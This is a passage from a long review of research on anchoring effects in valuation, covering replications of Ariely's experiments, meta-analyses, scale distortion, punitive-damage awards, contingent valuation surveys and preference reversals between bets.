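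Uri and colleagues also checked whether the original results could be chance findings selected from many unpublished attempts. Researchers who report only their successes tend to produce many p-values just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Of the five p-values that Uri and colleagues took from the 2003 paper, four were below 0.01 and the fifth was below 0.02, which makes selective reporting unlikely. This check can't rule out fabrication, because someone who invents data can make the p-values as small as they like.

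### When everyone knows the number is random

Students may treat their social security number as relevant to the value of a keyboard, even though it isn't. Fudenberg and colleagues mention that a third of the participants in one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments thought the number from their digits was informative, and that in another, 57 percent thought the experimenter wanted it to influence them. Some of the anchoring effect may therefore come from people trying to make sensible use of what they take to be a hint.

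Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, tried to make it obvious to participants that the anchor was random. An experimenter brought a ten-sided die to each of 316 participants, who sat in closed cubicles in Amsterdam. Each participant rolled the die twice to produce a price from €0 to €9.90, so a six and a four became €6.40. Participants then said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and named the lowest price they would accept. The wines had cost €6.00 or €7.50 in the shop, so the anchors covered a plausible range.

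Participants whose rolls were in the top fifth asked for €6.74 on average, and those in the bottom fifth asked for €6.29, a ratio of 1.07 and not a significant difference. For each extra euro on the die, the asking price rose by about 2 cents, with a confidence interval of −10 to 14 cents. This interval excludes the 19 to 26 cents per dollar found in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, although those measured WTP. Unlike the noise replication, this experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the usual size.

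Ioannidis and colleagues then compared 19 earlier and current studies in which people made real decisions. They classed an anchor as informative if it could reasonably affect a price, as questionable if participants might have misread it as relevant, and as uninformative if the experimenters had made clear that it was random. Uninformative anchors had no effect on average, while the other two kinds had a sizable one. They conclude that a meaningless number can affect what people say a thing is worth if they mistake it for information, but not if they know it is meaningless.

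However, the evidence for a zero effect is thin, because all the results with uninformative anchors come from their own experiment and the UCLA experiments. They also put the cards that Yoon and colleagues used in the questionable class, because they thought the instructions left open some connection between the card and the true price. But the instructions did say that the price would be determined randomly. If a drawn card counts as transparently random, then an uninformative anchor has affected valuations in at least one study.

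Participants in the Amsterdam experiment were also willing to revise their prices for the wine after seeing what others would pay, so the fact that those prices didn't follow a die doesn't mean they were fixed. After naming their prices, participants traded bottles in groups of two or eight, where they could see one another's offers, and then named a price again. On average, their prices were €2.06 from their group's initial average before trading and €1.64 from its new average afterwards. They may have learned something about the shop price from one another, or they may have just conformed.

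### The average effect

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies from 24 articles. They estimated the average correlation between the anchor and the price people named, using a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between studies. The average was 0.267, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.194 to 0.338.

A correlation of zero means that the anchor doesn't help predict the price, and a correlation of one means that the price rises linearly with the anchor. At a correlation of 0.267, anchors account for about 7 percent of the variation in prices (0.267 squared). If anchors and prices both followed a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people with above-median anchors would name above-median prices, compared with 50 if anchors had no effect.

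A modest correlation can accompany a large difference in average offers. In the first experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the correlations for the two dinners were 0.37 and 0.41, yet students with the highest numbers offered almost twice as much as those with the lowest. Offers varied widely within each group, so most of the variation was unrelated to the number.

The average also combines very different results. Li and colleagues estimate that 88 percent of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between roughly 0 and 0.5. The kind of anchor seems to matter. The average correlation was 0.205 for explicitly random numbers, 0.275 for unexplained fixed numbers, and 0.415 for numbers with some relevance to the product, such as a price that someone else had supposedly paid. This ranking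 supports the idea that people partly treat anchors as information. But random numbers seem to have an effect too, since their average is based on 23 studies and its confidence interval, from 0.136 to 0.272, excludes zero.

The average correlation was 0.307 in studies with only hypothetical decisions and 0.163 in studies where every participant faced at least one real decision, but incentives had no discernible effect once Li and colleagues accounted for other differences between the studies. Effects were generally smaller in later studies. Small studies with weak results seem to be scarce, which may mean that some went unpublished. A formal test for this was not significant, but Li and colleagues allow that their average could be too high. Maniadis is an author of this meta-analysis, the UCLA paper and the noise replication, so the three sceptical papers do not come from independent teams.

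*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a recent meta-analysis in *Management Science*, reports a Hedges' g of 0.825. Hedges' g is the difference between the average answers after a high and a low anchor, divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so it is on a different scale from the correlation of 0.267 above. With two groups of equal size, a g of 0.825 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, and a correlation of 0.267 to a g of about 0.55.

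The larger figure, 0.825, measures how much anchors affect numerical judgements in general, while Li and colleagues included only what people would pay or accept. There is some reason to expect a difference. Yoon and colleagues note that when researchers repeated the classic anchoring questions about facts with 36 groups of participants, the effects were stronger than in the original studies, but results for prices have been inconsistent. The correlation of 0.205 is therefore the best estimate of how arbitrary a price is when the anchor is a random number.

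### Testing whether valuations stay coherent

These averages all describe levels. A correlation between anchors and prices can show how arbitrary the prices are, but it can't show whether people still value better products more. Ioannidis and colleagues offered each participant a single wine, so they had nothing to compare it with. Few replications have tested order or ratios, but some of the published averages allow a rough check. These are the average prices of the two dinners in the first experiment by Yoon and colleagues:

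| Student's number | Normal dinner | Fancy dinner | Fancy ÷ normal | Fancy − normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | $20.06 | $27.62 | 1.38 | $7.56 |
| 20–39 | $28.04 | $42.27 | 1.51 | $14.23 |
| 41–65 | $30.87 | $43.13 | 1.40 | $12.26 |
| 66–78 | $36.74 | $51.87 | 1.41 | $15.13 |
| 79–99 | $35.52 | $51.35 | 1.45 | $15.83 |

The price of the normal dinner rose by 77 percent from the lowest group to the highest, and that of the fancy dinner rose by 86 percent. The fancy dinner was priced at about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as the normal one in every group, while the dollar difference between them doubled. These results closely match the wine prices from 2003 and come from a laboratory with no connection to Ariely.

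The second experiment by Yoon and colleagues gave less consistent results. The fancy dinner again cost more in all five groups, but the ratio varied from 1.20 to 1.66. It was lowest in the groups with the lowest and highest anchors, so it did not rise or fall steadily with the anchor. The groups had only 15 to 18 students each, so the variation may be due to chance.

As in 2003, ratios between unrelated products were less stable. In the first experiment, a fancy dinner was worth 2.9 boxes of chocolates to the students with the lowest numbers and 4.3 to those with the highest. This may be because most of the numbers were too high to be believable prices for chocolates but believable for a dinner, so they raised the price of the dinner more. If so, a shared anchor predictably distorts exchange rates in favour of products whose usual prices are near it.

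The order of the six products was steadier. In the first experiment, 13 of the 15 pairs of products came out in the same order in all five groups. Only close neighbours changed places, the keyboard with the fancy dinner and the art book with the mouse. In the second experiment, 12 pairs kept their order.

The UCLA prices suggest that the anchor did not cause the few reversals. The numbers had no detectable effect on WTP there, yet only 13 of the 15 pairs kept the same order in every group. Two or three reversals are therefore about what one would expect from comparing small groups of different people. Like the classroom averages from 2003, these prices don't show how individual students ranked the items.

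The experiment in which students drew a new card for each product gives more reason to doubt that the order of valuations is stable. One student might draw $28 for the art book and $5 for the mouse, while another draws $5 for the book and $30 for the mouse. If prices rise by 26 cents for each dollar on the card, the first student's price should be about $6 higher than the second's for the book and about $6.50 lower for the mouse. The cards would shift the price of the book relative to the mouse by about $12.50. Students in the first experiment valued the mouse at only about $2 more than the book on average, so this shift could easily reverse their order.

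This calculation applies an average effect to two products, and the true figure for either may differ. But it supports the suspicion that the classroom prices were coherent partly because each student had the same anchor for every product. The prices alone can't show whether a student would also choose differently between the book and the mouse.

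## Tests of whether an anchor moves the preference or only the number

A student who draws a high card for the art book will probably name a high price for it, but she may not want the book any more than before. One reading of anchoring is that the card changes only how she converts her liking for the book into dollars. The other is that it changes which trades she will accept, so she would also be less willing to swap the book for the mouse.

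Even if an anchor moves only the number, it can change what people buy. Someone who names $30 for the wine instead of $10 will buy it at prices she would otherwise have refused, so the anchor has changed how she trades money for wine. The two readings differ on choices that don't involve money. To test between them, an experimenter can show people an amount of money and later ask them to compare two things without pricing either. Ariely and colleagues did this at the end of two of their noise experiments.

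### Rankings and choices without prices

After the experiment with higher stakes, the 90 students ranked 11 unpleasant events, including hearing 300 seconds of the noise, by how annoying they found them. The noise had an average rank of 5.1, between missing a bus by a few seconds (4.3) and discovering that a new carton of milk was spoiled (5.2). Running out of toothpaste at night came last, at 8.1.

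Students with high digits had asked for 62 percent more money than students with low digits, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the noise (p = 0.25). The order of the durations, which had also affected prices, made no detectable difference to the rankings either (p = 0.64). The correlation between a student's digits and the rank she gave the noise was −0.096. If rank 1 meant the most annoying event, as it does in the published averages, students with higher digits found the noise slightly more annoying, which is what a changed preference would produce, though chance could also produce it.

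With 90 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.30 and 0.11. The gap in prices between the two groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, so the anchor probably affected the ranking less than it affected the prices. A weaker effect on the ranking remains possible, but a ranking can easily miss one, because a student could come to dislike the noise somewhat more without changing its rank. The students also disagreed widely, with average ranks running from 4.3 to 8.1, when full agreement would have produced a range of 1 to 11.

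The other check came after the experiment with three anchors. The experimenter slowly closed a vise on each student's finger until it began to hurt, then tightened it by another millimetre. The students again heard their first sound and answered their first question, which was about 10 cents for some and 90 cents for others. Then they said whether they would prefer 30 seconds of the sound or 30 seconds of the vise.

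The sound was chosen by 72 percent of the students who had started with 10 cents and 64 percent of those who had started with 90 cents (p = 0.52). These percentages are consistent with 16 and 14 students in groups of 22, a difference of two people. The true difference could be as large as 36 percentage points in the same direction or 18 points in the opposite direction. An experiment of this size would detect even a 40-point difference only about four times in five.

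A single choice can also hide a change in preference. A student who much prefers the sound to the vise will choose the sound even if an anchor has made it seem somewhat worse. Only students who were close to indifferent could switch. A more sensitive test would find the point at which each person switches.

### A trade between noise and vinegar

The last of the six experiments measured that point. Ariely and colleagues wanted to know whether the two null results meant that an anchor's influence is narrow, or whether arbitrary valuations arise only with something as abstract as money. They recruited 59 people on the Berkeley campus, who tasted a mixture of equal parts Gatorade and vinegar and listened to the noise. Half then considered whether they would rather drink two ounces of the mixture or hear one minute of the noise, and the other half considered the same choice with three minutes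 of noise.

After this hypothetical question, the participants made real choices. For drinks of one, two and four ounces, they went down a list of noise durations from ten seconds to eight minutes and marked whether they would take the noise or the drink. The experimenter then picked one line at random, and the participant had to do what she had chosen on that line.

People who had considered one minute of noise preferred the noise to the drink up to an average of 82 seconds, and people who had considered three minutes preferred it up to an average of 162 seconds. Averaged over the three drinks, this was about 35 seconds of noise per ounce in the one-minute group and 69 in the three-minute group. Both groups tolerated longer noises to avoid larger drinks, so their answers were as orderly as the prices in the other experiments. The difference between the groups was statistically significant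 (p < 0.0001) and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55, at least as strong as the effect of the digits on prices.

In this experiment, an anchor shifted the exchange rate between two experiences. This is harder to explain by how people use an answer scale, because every line on the list was an actual trade. Anything a reward model learned from these trades would also depend on the anchor. The result is still consistent with the earlier checks, where the anchor was an amount of money and the later comparison involved no amounts, because here both the anchor and the answers were durations. All three results fit the rule that an anchor mainly affects answers in its own units.

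The participants' dislike of the noise may never have changed. Someone who has just thought about three minutes of noise may feel that two minutes is short, agree to it, and find out later that it is long. She would have misjudged the trade without changing how much she minds the noise. The experimenters also chose the durations of one and three minutes themselves instead of using a random device, so some participants may have taken the question as a hint about what a reasonable swap would be. And the result comes from a single experiment with 59 people.

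Ariely and colleagues suggest that although a student's digits affect her price for the rare wine, they might have little effect on whether she swaps it for a different kind of good. None of their experiments tested such a swap.

### Scale distortion

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's 2012 theory of anchoring, scale distortion, holds that an anchor changes the number a person gives without changing their impression of the object. The anchor does this by changing how large other numbers on the same scale seem. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) illustrates the idea with a giraffe. Without an anchor, someone might guess that it weighs 1,000 pounds. After considering a very small weight, they picture the same giraffe, but 1,000 pounds now seems too heavy for it, so they guess lower.

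The same could happen with the wine. After a student considers $10, $25 might seem like a lot, so she would name a lower price even though she likes the wine just as much. If an anchor changes how large all dollar amounts seem, it should raise or lower the prices people name for different goods together, as the digits roughly did in the classroom. It should not change how many boxes of chocolates she would trade for the bottle.

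In one experiment, Frederick and Mochon asked people to estimate the weight of a blue whale and then that of a giraffe. People who estimated the whale in pounds gave higher figures for the giraffe, also in pounds, than people who had not thought about a whale, but people who estimated the whale in tons did not. If thinking about a whale had changed how they pictured the giraffe, the unit shouldn't have mattered. The same pair later found that an anchor shifted estimates of a camera's price about as much whether people first compared the number with the price of a GPS device or with the price of the camera. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues have since replicated the basic effect of one estimate on the next in *Variations on anchoring* (2019).

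However, these tests often left out a step of the usual anchoring procedure. Ariely's students didn't just see a number before pricing the wine. They had to decide whether they would buy the wine at that price. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, suspected that an explicit comparison would carry the anchor's influence from one scale to another. They asked people to estimate the weight of an elephant in pounds or tons, and asked some of them whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant. Everyone then estimated the giraffe's weight in pounds. A control group that skipped the elephant gave an average of 1,131 pounds. The other averages, in pounds, were:

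| Estimate of the elephant | No comparison question | Comparison question |
|---|---|---|
| In pounds | 1,488 | 1,593 |
| In tons | 1,065 | 1,588 |

The results matched Frederick and Mochon's unless participants first compared the giraffe with the elephant. When they did, the elephant raised estimates of the giraffe by about the same amount in either unit. One explanation is selective accessibility, the theory that a comparison brings to mind information consistent with the anchor. Someone who compares a giraffe with an elephant thinks of what makes a giraffe heavy, and her impression of the giraffe changes. A student who asks herself whether a wine is worth $80 might likewise think of its good qualities and come to want it more. That would affect her trade for chocolates as well as her price.

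The comparison may also have led people to convert tons into pounds, in which case scale distortion could still have produced the effect. To rule this out, Harris and Speekenbrink used weight and height, which people can't easily convert into each other. One group estimated a wolf's weight in pounds, said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than a wolf, and then estimated the giraffe's height in feet. Their height estimates averaged 16.5 feet, compared with 19.8 feet in a group that answered only the last question.

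The follow-up experiment casts some doubt on this apparent change in people's impression of the giraffe. People first compared the giraffe's weight with a random number of pounds, either a little over 100 or a little over 4,000. Those given the low number then guessed its height at 15.3 feet, those given the high number guessed 15.7, and a group given no number guessed 17.1. If the anchor had changed how tall the giraffe seemed, the high number should have raised guesses above those of the group given no number. Answering any question about weight first may lower guesses about height, and the wolf experiment had no high anchor to rule this out.

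Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested how long an anchor's effect lasts. If the most recent number people see on a scale distorts how they use it, a newer number should replace that distortion. He had 512 people compare 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with 13 random numbers of metres. They estimated the size of each object after finishing all the comparisons, so twelve other questions in metres always came between an object's anchor and its estimate. Estimates were still about 234 metres higher with the highest anchors than with the lowest. The anchor for the previous object on the list had no clear effect (18 metres, with a confidence interval from −10 to 46).

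Anchors also seem to have lasting effects on valuations. Students who priced three sounds, each after a different anchor, were still influenced most by the first anchor. Bahník cites a study by Yoon and Fong in which anchors affected what people would pay for goods even eight weeks later, although the participants had seen several dollar anchors. A momentary change in how large a dollar amount seems can't explain this on its own.

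But an anchor that changes only the number could explain the first price, and memory could explain the later ones. Bahník suggests that people may construct a value for a product when they first compare it with an anchor, then recall that value later. If so, an effect that lasts eight weeks shows only that students remember their first price, and a student who remembers $30 may not want the wine any more than one who remembers $10.

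One possible test is to check whether anchoring persists when people don't answer with numbers. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, report that anchoring vanished in two studies of factual estimates where people answered on a visual scale or picked one of two options. They had changed the format to get faster answers, not to test scale distortion. In contrast, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2006), in *The long and short of it*, found that physical anchors influenced people's attempts to reproduce a length, weight or loudness they had just experienced. Anchoring can therefore happen without numerical answers, but neither result concerns what people prefer.

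### Scales without a modulus

Researchers who study the senses have long worked with ratings whose overall level is arbitrary. They play a listener a tone, tell her to call its loudness 100, and ask her to rate other tones in proportion, so a tone that sounds twice as loud gets 200. The reference number is called the modulus. If all listeners use the same modulus, their ratings can be compared.

Without a modulus, each listener picks her own starting point and keeps her later numbers in proportion to it. Someone comparing two listeners' numbers might therefore conclude that they hear very different things, when they differ only in the unit they use.

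An anchor may work like a modulus that the experimenter supplies by accident. On this view, a student with high digits and one with low digits want the wine equally and differ only in the number they start from. If so, people's numbers should vary widely even without an anchor, and their judgements should agree much better on a scale with fixed ends. A study of mock jurors found both patterns.

### Punitive damages

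Punitive damages are money a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the victim. American juries set them with little guidance and sometimes reach very different sums. *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book by Cass Sunstein and four coauthors, mentions two identical cases against BMW, argued in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other none.

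Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, trace such differences to the dollar scale. Their companion paper, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), describes the same experiment less technically. Each of 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, read ten short accounts of a customer suing a company over an injury. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in four of the accounts, the severity of the injury, which made 28 versions. In every version, the court had already awarded the victim $200,000 in compensation.

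Three groups of participants responded without seeing an anchor. One rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The third named an amount in punitive damages.

Men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the cases almost identically by how much punishment they deserved, even though women gave somewhat higher ratings than men. The typical correlation between two groups' average ratings was 0.99.

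To see how well juries would agree, the researchers simulated them. For each version of a case, they drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the jury's verdict. They repeated this with new juries until they had 60 sets of 28 verdicts, then correlated the sets with one another. They also tried larger juries. The typical correlations were:

| Answer | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
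| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

For the case with the highest punishment ratings, the median award was $2 million, but 95 percent of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

The low correlation for dollars could arise even if every juror knew which cases were worse. Suppose one juror would award $100,000 in a mild case and $200,000 in a severe one, and another would award $1 million and $2 million. They agree that the severe case deserves twice as much. But if the first juror hears only the severe case and the second only the mild one, the company that behaved better pays five times as much. Extreme awards also strongly affect a correlation in dollars. Sunstein and colleagues accept that real awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios, but point out that plaintiffs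 and defendants receive or pay the actual dollar amounts.

The researchers treated the median award of all participants as the community's view and tried to predict it from single juries. Punishment ratings, converted into dollars with a formula, gave a typical error less than half that of juries who had named dollars directly. The researchers fitted the formula to the same awards they were trying to predict, so it would probably do a little worse on new cases. The result is still good evidence for the first reading. People seem to share a view of how bad each case is, and much of the disagreement arises when they have to express it in dollars.

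However, some of the agreement comes from the choice of cases. The average punishment ratings fall into three clusters. Half of the 28 versions scored between 4.2 and 5.1, eight scored between 2.4 and 3.3, and six scored below 1.3. Juries could reach a high correlation by agreeing on which cluster a case belonged to, even if they disagreed about the order within each cluster. As with the two wines, easy comparisons make order look more stable than it may be. The scale also stops at 6, which rules out extreme answers and makes people look more alike.

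Participants set larger dollar awards against larger companies but did not give them higher punishment ratings, presumably because it takes more money to hurt a larger company. A rating is therefore not just a less noisy dollar award, since it leaves out company size, which participants thought relevant to the amount. Ratings also depended less on the case when participants had nothing to compare it with. Each participant judged one case alone before seeing the rest, and these first ratings tended to be closer to the middle of the scale.

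Real jurors discuss a case before they decide, but the simulated juries could not. Sunstein and his coauthors later ran experiments with more than 600 mock juries and again found agreement in moral judgements but erratic awards. Feigenson reports in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of their book, that deliberation made awards larger and more variable. Exxon funded the original experiment and, like any large company, stands to gain from limits on punitive damages. The researchers say Exxon bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

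The experiment had no anchor, so it doesn't directly test whether an anchor leaves the underlying judgement unchanged. Sunstein and colleagues mention another experiment in which awards rose with the amount the plaintiff had demanded. They think the demand most likely changed the dollar figure without making jurors want a harsher punishment. A test of this would have to vary the demand and ask jurors for ratings as well as dollar amounts.

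### What a dollar already means

Ariely and colleagues reject the comparison between prices and loudness ratings because dollars, unlike points on a loudness scale, already have a meaning that people learn in daily life, and this meaning in effect serves as a modulus.

This objection is weaker for punitive damages than for wine. A juror knows what $20 buys, but she has probably never worked out how many millions it takes to punish a manufacturer, so the dollar scale may be nearly as unfamiliar to her as a loudness scale. Students pricing wine or half a minute of noise deal in amounts they spend every week, yet anchors affected their prices too.

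Suppose she knows that lunch costs $12 and would give up two lunches for the bottle. Her price should then be about $24, whatever her digits are. If she names $40, either the anchor has changed how many lunches the wine is worth to her, or she didn't use what she knows about the price of lunch. To tell which, the experimenters could have her consider the price from her digits and then ask how many lunches she would give up for the wine, without mentioning dollars in the question.

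## Surveys and choice tasks in which sensitivities fade and orders reverse

The participants in the anchoring experiments priced options in a consistent order whatever number they had seen first, but they had help comparing them. They priced several lengths of the same noise within minutes, and they knew from magazine scores which wine was better. Without such help, people can become almost insensitive to quantity, and they may choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

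### Surveys about lakes, birds and wilderness

Public goods such as clean air have no market price because everyone benefits from them, whether or not they pay. Economists estimate their value through contingent valuation, a survey method in which they describe a policy and ask people how much they would pay for it. People should presumably offer more for a policy that achieves more. Researchers call it scope insensitivity when these offers barely change with the size of the benefit.

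In the best-known example, *Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more tax to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than to protect those in one small area. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, traces this claim to a graph that Kahneman presented in the 1980s without a statistical test. Carson reads the graph as showing that residents would pay about 50 percent more for the whole province than for the small area, Muskoka. That is a modest increase for so many more lakes, but the example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

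Kahneman and Knetsch also surveyed residents of greater Vancouver, and *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* (Bishop, 2018) reproduces their averages. One group priced a long list of services that included protecting wildlife, controlling air pollution and preparing for disasters, and averaged $136. Another group priced only disaster preparation and averaged $152. A third group priced only better equipment and personnel for rescues, which are one part of disaster preparation, and averaged $123. The medians did not differ significantly.

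The two groups that had priced more than rescues then said how much of their money should go to the smaller items. People who priced the rescue improvements alone valued them at $123, compared with $75 for those who had started with disaster preparation and $14 for those who had started with the full list. The value of the same service therefore varied almost ninefold, although nobody had seen an anchor. Carson replies that economic theory predicts a lower value for a good that comes later in a sequence, because people have already committed money to other things. This can explain why $14 is less than $123, but not why the full list was worth hardly more than the rescue service alone.

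In another survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Some people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggest that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a price on how they feel about it, so the number of birds has little effect on their offer.

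The table compares this survey with others that Kahneman and colleagues cite and with the noise experiments of 2003. The last column shows the percentage by which the price would rise each time the quantity doubled, assuming that percentage stayed the same.

| What people valued | Quantity multiplied by | Price multiplied by | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.10 | 1% |
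| Wilderness areas protected | 57 | 1.28 | 4% |
| Noise, first answers of different people | 6 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Deaths from chlorinated water | about 600 | 4.03 | 16% |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 | 1.29 | 17% |
| Noise, several lengths priced by each person | 6 | 2.36 | 39% |

If every bird or second of noise counted equally, the last column would show 100 percent. A smaller figure can be reasonable, since someone may value a fiftieth wilderness area less than the first. But it is hard to believe that the last 198,000 birds are worth only a tenth as much as the first 2,000. The people who priced several lengths of noise responded to quantity much more strongly than anyone else in the table, though the goods are too different for a close comparison.

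### The defence of contingent valuation

Richard Carson led the economic study behind the government's damage claim for the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He and his colleagues used a survey to estimate that Americans would pay about $3 billion to prevent a similar spill. Exxon sponsored research that found such surveys unreliable, and Carson notes that Kahneman testified for oil and chemical companies. Both sides therefore have ties to parties with a lot of money at stake.

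Carson (2012) objects in *Contingent Valuation* that people in the bird survey also read what share of the population would die. The shares for the three numbers of birds were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". He thinks professional ecologists would have treated these as similar losses too. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey with shares of 1 and 10 percent, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

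The objection has some force, because a person may care more about the survival of a species than about the number of birds that drown. But if 200,000 birds are about 2 percent of the population, 2,000 are about 0.02 percent, so the shares differed by the same factor of 100 as the numbers. The phrase "much less than 1%" obscured this difference, so people could hardly respond to it. The survey is therefore poor evidence that they don't care about scale, but good evidence that a figure they can't interpret has little effect on their answers.

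Carson also found 30 comparisons in which separate groups offered significantly different amounts for larger and smaller goods. In two large surveys with personal interviews, one about pollution off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone in Australia, people offered almost twice as much for the larger good. He concludes that insensitivity is not inevitable with this method, but that it still tends to occur when people have to value small risks or one part of a programme with several benefits.

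Kahneman and colleagues dispute the Los Angeles result. The smaller good was the recovery of two obscure fish, the white croaker and the kelp bass, and the larger good added the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. People may have offered more for the larger good because they like eagles, not because it covered more species. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to ask another group about the birds alone and see whether adding the fish raised offers.

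Even without this dispute, a significant difference would show only that people respond in the right direction. The economist Peter Diamond proposed a stricter test, in which the amount a person would pay for a whole should equal what they would pay for one part plus what they would pay for the other part once they have the first. Kahneman and colleagues think surveys will rarely pass it. Carson answers that people don't pass it with market goods either, and cites an experiment in which students failed it with coffee and pizza. This is a reason not to hold surveys to a stricter standard than market choices, but it weakens the case for stable sensitivity, because the students failed even with familiar goods.

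### Pricing one quantity or both

In a 1998 experiment that Ariely and colleagues describe, Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people what they would pay for ordinary goods such as toilet paper, applesauce and tuna. Some people priced either a small or a large quantity of each product, and others priced both. People offered more for the larger quantity under both designs, but the difference was 2.5 times as large when each person priced both quantities.

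These shoppers did not need to imagine an unfamiliar policy or trust a government to carry it out. Their answers also had nothing to do with the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which Kahneman and Knetsch used to explain the Vancouver results. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reported 11 experiments that generally counted against that explanation for public goods too. The order of the two quantities was the same in both procedures, but how sensitive people were to quantity depended on the procedure.

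It isn't obvious which procedure gives the better measure. Someone who sees a large and a small pack of tuna may remember that quantity matters and use one pack as a standard for the other. She may also guess that the experimenter wants to see a difference. Ariely and colleagues point out that comparison can reduce an effect too. If some people judge a résumé with a black name and others judge the same résumé with a white name, the two groups may rate the applicants differently. A person who sees both résumés will probably notice that only the name has changed and, unless she means to discriminate, will try to treat them alike. Comparison seems to bring people's answers closer to what they think should matter, so they give more weight to the quantity of tuna and less to the applicant's race.

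People who compare quantities may still use them oddly. Kahneman and Ritov showed each person many messages, each saying that the population of a species had declined by some percentage, and asked how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to that species. Both the species and the percentage varied. Kahneman and colleagues report that larger declines drew larger contributions, but that a larger decline added about the same number of dollars for popular and unpopular species. If someone cares much more about each dolphin than about each member of a less popular species, an extra 10 percent decline among dolphins should increase her contribution more. People instead seem to have treated the decline as a separate reason to help, and added it to their fondness for the animal.

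People also do not always correct an inconsistency once they have seen it. *Contingent valuation in health care and the persistence of embedding effects without the warm glow* reports that the amount people would pay for a vaccination depended on what it was bundled with, even among participants who recognised that this was strange. Interviews with them suggested that their preferences may have been incomplete.

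### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In all of these surveys, people could be too insensitive to quantity and still rank the options in the right order. Preference reversals affect the order. The classic cases involve two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. The bets below are invented.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
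|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 90% | $10 | $9 |
| Long shot | 30% | $30 | $9 |

Suppose a woman would rather play the safe bet than the long shot. When the experimenter asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $8 for the safe bet and $11 for the long shot. Her prices rank the bets in the opposite order from her choice.

If she is willing to buy at the same prices, someone can profit from the contradiction. He buys the safe bet from her for $8 and sells her the long shot for $11. He then offers her the safe bet in exchange for the long shot, and she agrees because she prefers the safe bet. She now has the bet she started with and $3 less.

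The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported reversals of this kind in 1971. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, while the opposite reversal was much less common. Random mistakes should have produced both kinds at similar rates. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or another flaw in the procedure caused the reversals, and in 1979 they published experiments meant to remove such flaws. The reversals persisted when people played for real money.

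The woman's preferences may have no consistent order, or they may have one that her prices don't reflect. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished these explanations by adding a third option, an amount of cash between the two prices. In this example, the woman would also choose between each bet and $9.

- If she takes the long shot over $9, and $9 over the safe bet, her choices run in a circle. She prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safe bet, so there is no best option.
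- If she takes $9 over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, because she said she would not sell it for less than $11.
- If she takes the safe bet over $9, she has underpriced the safe bet, because she said she would sell it for $8.

She may also do both of the last two. Tversky and his coauthors found that overpricing of the long shot caused most of the reversals and that few people made circular choices. They attributed the overpricing to what they called compatibility. Because a price is in dollars, people give more weight to the prize, which is also in dollars, when they name a price than when they choose. The $30 may work much like an anchor, from which the woman adjusts downwards but not far enough. This fits the earlier finding that anchors mainly affect answers in their own units.

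The diagnosis gives some support to the view that preference orders are stable. If most people choose consistently among two bets and a sum of cash, they do have an order, and a researcher who relies on prices will get it wrong. But choices can be consistent and still distorted, because people may consistently give too much weight to the chance of winning when they choose. The test shows that prices and choices disagree and that choices usually agree with one another, but it doesn't show what the bets are worth to anyone.

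### Judging options together or apart

People also usually price one item at a time but see the options side by side when they choose. Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that this difference can reverse an order even when people name prices in both cases. He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One dictionary had twice as many entries as the other, but its cover was torn. When each person saw only one dictionary, people offered more for the smaller, intact one. People who saw both offered more for the larger, torn one.

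Someone who sees a single music dictionary can easily tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know how many entries such a dictionary should have. When she sees two dictionaries side by side, she can tell that the torn one has twice as many entries, and she may decide that this matters more than the tear. The order of preference reverses because the comparison makes the number of entries easier to judge.

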